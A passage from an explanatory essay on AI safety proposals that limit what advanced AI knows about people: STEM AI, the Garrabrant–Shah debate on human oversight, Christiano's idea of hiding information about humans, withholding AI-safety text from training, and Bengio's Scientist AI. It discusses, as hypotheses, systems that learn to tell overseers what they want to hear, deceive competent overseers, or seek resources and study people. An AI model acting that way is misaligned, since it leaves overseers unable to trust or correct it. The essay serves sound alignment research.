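- A system that considers only its own field could create another system that doesn't.
- Developers might find it harder to train a strong system on scientific problems than on language.
- A system limited to science and engineering can't do many of the jobs for which people want advanced AI.
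- It couldn't help to align other AI systems with human wishes, because that requires thinking about people.

The last weakness is that the plan could be counterproductive, because STEM AI might provide technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe. Hubinger suggested that STEM AI could work on technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in software, but he was unsure whether this would be possible or useful.

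Theorem proving gives only a rough idea of how hard the training would be. AlphaProof solved olympiad problems, but it learned from human text, so it can't serve as an example of STEM AI. Minimo trained without human text and proved only much easier theorems. The two systems also differed greatly in size and computing power, so the gap between their results doesn't show that strong mathematics requires human text.

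Shah gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman scientific work without human models. AlphaFold learned from structures that researchers had measured in laboratories. Their choice of proteins may reflect human interests such as medicine, but the measurements describe nature. AlphaFold is a good example of a narrow system, but Shah would still bet that an AI system can't be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people.

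### Human oversight as a source of knowledge about people

AlphaZero's reward depended only on the results of its games, and nobody corrected its reasoning. This is acceptable in chess, where the worst result of a bad plan is a lost game. For more consequential work, many safety researchers want people to check how a system reaches its conclusions. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In another, iterated amplification, a system learns from people who solve hard problems with the help of earlier versions of the system.

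Garrabrant and Shah realised during their conversation that this kind of oversight would teach a system about people. Feedback on reasoning depends partly on what human judges find clear, convincing or suspicious, whereas feedback on results can be almost independent of human psychology, as when a simulated bridge either stands or falls. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold for a physics system, though he stressed that he had made up the number. For a system that works in sales, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

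The point counts against both positions. Garrabrant saw knowledge of people as a drawback of human oversight, while Shah saw losing that oversight as a drawback of avoiding human models, and probably a large one, because people who check a system's reasoning may catch a dangerous method that produced good results. Garrabrant accepted that a system that discovered its own way of reasoning might be very hard to understand. He described the two risks as different in kind, declined to say which was greater, and wanted research on both.

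Shah was slightly more pessimistic than Garrabrant about whether a system without human models could work, be safer and prevent a catastrophe. But he was much more optimistic about the alternative, iterated amplification, which he judged more than a hundred times as likely to succeed when he considered the whole plan as well as its risks. Garrabrant didn't expect any plan to work, so he thought an unlikely one with different risks was worth exploring. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how well people can oversee AI systems, rather than what human models do.

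Some forms of oversight convey much less about people than others. Lean checks proofs without human judgment, although it examines only the finished proof, not the search that produced it. People can also inspect a trained system and decide only whether to keep it, which conveys far less than correcting its reasoning throughout training. But developers who distrust the system's reasoning can then only discard the system, not teach it to reason better.

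### How a human model could form later

Shah's main claim in the conversation was that a system's task determines how much it models people, more than the source of its feedback does. Two examples from Silver and Sutton's paper on experience illustrate this. A program rewarded for designing materials with high tensile strength can succeed without knowing anything about people. A language tutor rewarded for its pupils' exam results has to learn what confuses them, what keeps them practising and perhaps what makes them give up. Even if the tutor started with random parameters and never saw a human example, training would still push it to model people. Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from consequences therefore doesn't favour systems that know little about people.

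A system that trained alone can also learn about people after it is deployed. A household robot that keeps learning can find out what people complain about and which of its actions make them intervene. Freezing its parameters might slow this down but wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because a system with a memory can still learn during a task, as AdA did when it worked out hidden rules.

Specifying a task can also require knowledge of people before anyone deploys the system. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that their transport system is for human passengers, so it's hard to specify the problem without any modelling of people. But the specification could consist of numbers. If people would accept one plan in a million, singling out acceptable plans takes about 20 bits of information, and much of that could be limits on walking distance, waiting time and cost. A system could meet those limits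 without a model of why passengers dislike waiting.

But explicit specifications usually leave something out. A plan could satisfy every limit and still run noisy trains past bedrooms all night. People could notice the omission and add a rule, or the system could know enough about people to ask about it. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes the second approach with its proposed Engineer AI, which would produce designs along with proofs about them that conventional software could check. The system would still need what the paper calls "common ground" with its users to discuss their requirements. That common ground would be more than a trace of human design, though a model of people used to discuss requirements needn't cover their fears or weaknesses.

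Adding language later raises a similar problem. Suppose a company trains a system on simulated engineering and then wants it to take requests in English. If the company trains the same network on human text, the weak version probably fails, because the text describes what people believe and how they persuade each other. The company could instead use a separate language model to translate requests into formal specifications, much as a Gemini-based system translated problems for AlphaProof. This could keep knowledge of people out of the engineering system, but not out of the combined system. Auditors would also have to check the translator, since it could misstate what a user wants.

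Language models that write rewards or training worlds bring in human data at an earlier stage, and their effect depends on what they write. A robot can't learn much about people from a reward for spinning a pen, even if a language model wrote it. But in a simulated airline with simulated customers, a learner that started with random parameters would be rewarded for predicting when customers complain, accept an offer or change their minds. If the language model imitates customers accurately, the learner could acquire a useful model of people without meeting a person or reading human-written text. File sizes would then no longer give much reassurance, because the language model and everything it generated would count as part of the design.

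In all these cases, the threat to the weak version comes from people, or imitations of people, that affect a system's success. Move limits, piece encodings and physics engines are human designs too, but they don't create the same pressure. A developer who wanted to preserve the weak version would therefore do better to control a system's tasks and contacts than to remove every trace of human choice from its rules.

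### Withholding knowledge from more capable systems

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a narrower use of ignorance about humans in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers may want a system to answer questions honestly but reward it for answers that people judge to be correct. The system could then learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows. If it knew very little about people, answering honestly might be easier to learn than predicting their answers.

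Christiano doubted that this would work, because human artifacts in the system's surroundings would reveal something about how people think, and the training questions would reveal more. He also disliked making safety depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, which he compared to "security through obscurity". He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well. A reply to his post added that the system's knowledge of people would be hard to measure, because nobody can repeat the whole training process in worlds where people are different to see how much that knowledge changes.

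*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes withholding much less. A language model would still learn from human text, but not from writing about machine learning or AI safety. The paper argues that deceiving competent overseers takes a lot of knowledge about training, testing and what the overseers expect. Withholding that knowledge might help even if the model understands people in general. However, the model would still have most of its understanding of humans, and a system that can reason and learn may work out some of the missing knowledge for itself.

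Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues take the opposite approach in a prominent 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe a system named Scientist AI that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. To give trustworthy answers, it would have to distinguish what is true from what people say, since people can lie or be mistaken. That requires a theory of why people make the statements they do, so Scientist AI would need a good model of humans. Its safety would depend on preventing it from using that model to pursue a goal.

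| Proposal | Knowledge of people | Main source of safety |
|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | As little as possible | Inspection shows that the system considers only scientific problems |
| Engineer AI | Enough to discuss requirements | Conventional software checks its proofs |
| Text without writing on AI safety or machine learning | Extensive, with gaps | The system lacks knowledge that would help it deceive overseers |
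| Scientist AI | Extensive | Training avoids giving the system goals |

No published experiment seems to have compared two equally capable general systems, one with a model of humans and one without, to see which one people can audit more reliably. Such a comparison would be difficult because the most capable general systems learned from human text. Researchers can easily keep information about people out of AlphaZero's training, but AlphaZero is too limited to test what happens when a system has both the ability and a reason to learn about them.

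Shah expected this to matter more as systems improve. He thought STEM AI might be the less risky approach for a system somewhat more intelligent than people, but he was much more worried about it at higher levels of intelligence. A system with goals of its own might seek more resources and so have reason to study the outside world and the people in it, which it could learn about very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that people shouldn't keep making such a system more capable indefinitely. He wanted to use it for a limited time, perhaps to develop a technology such as brain scanning, and accepted that this would postpone the problem of human values rather than solve it.
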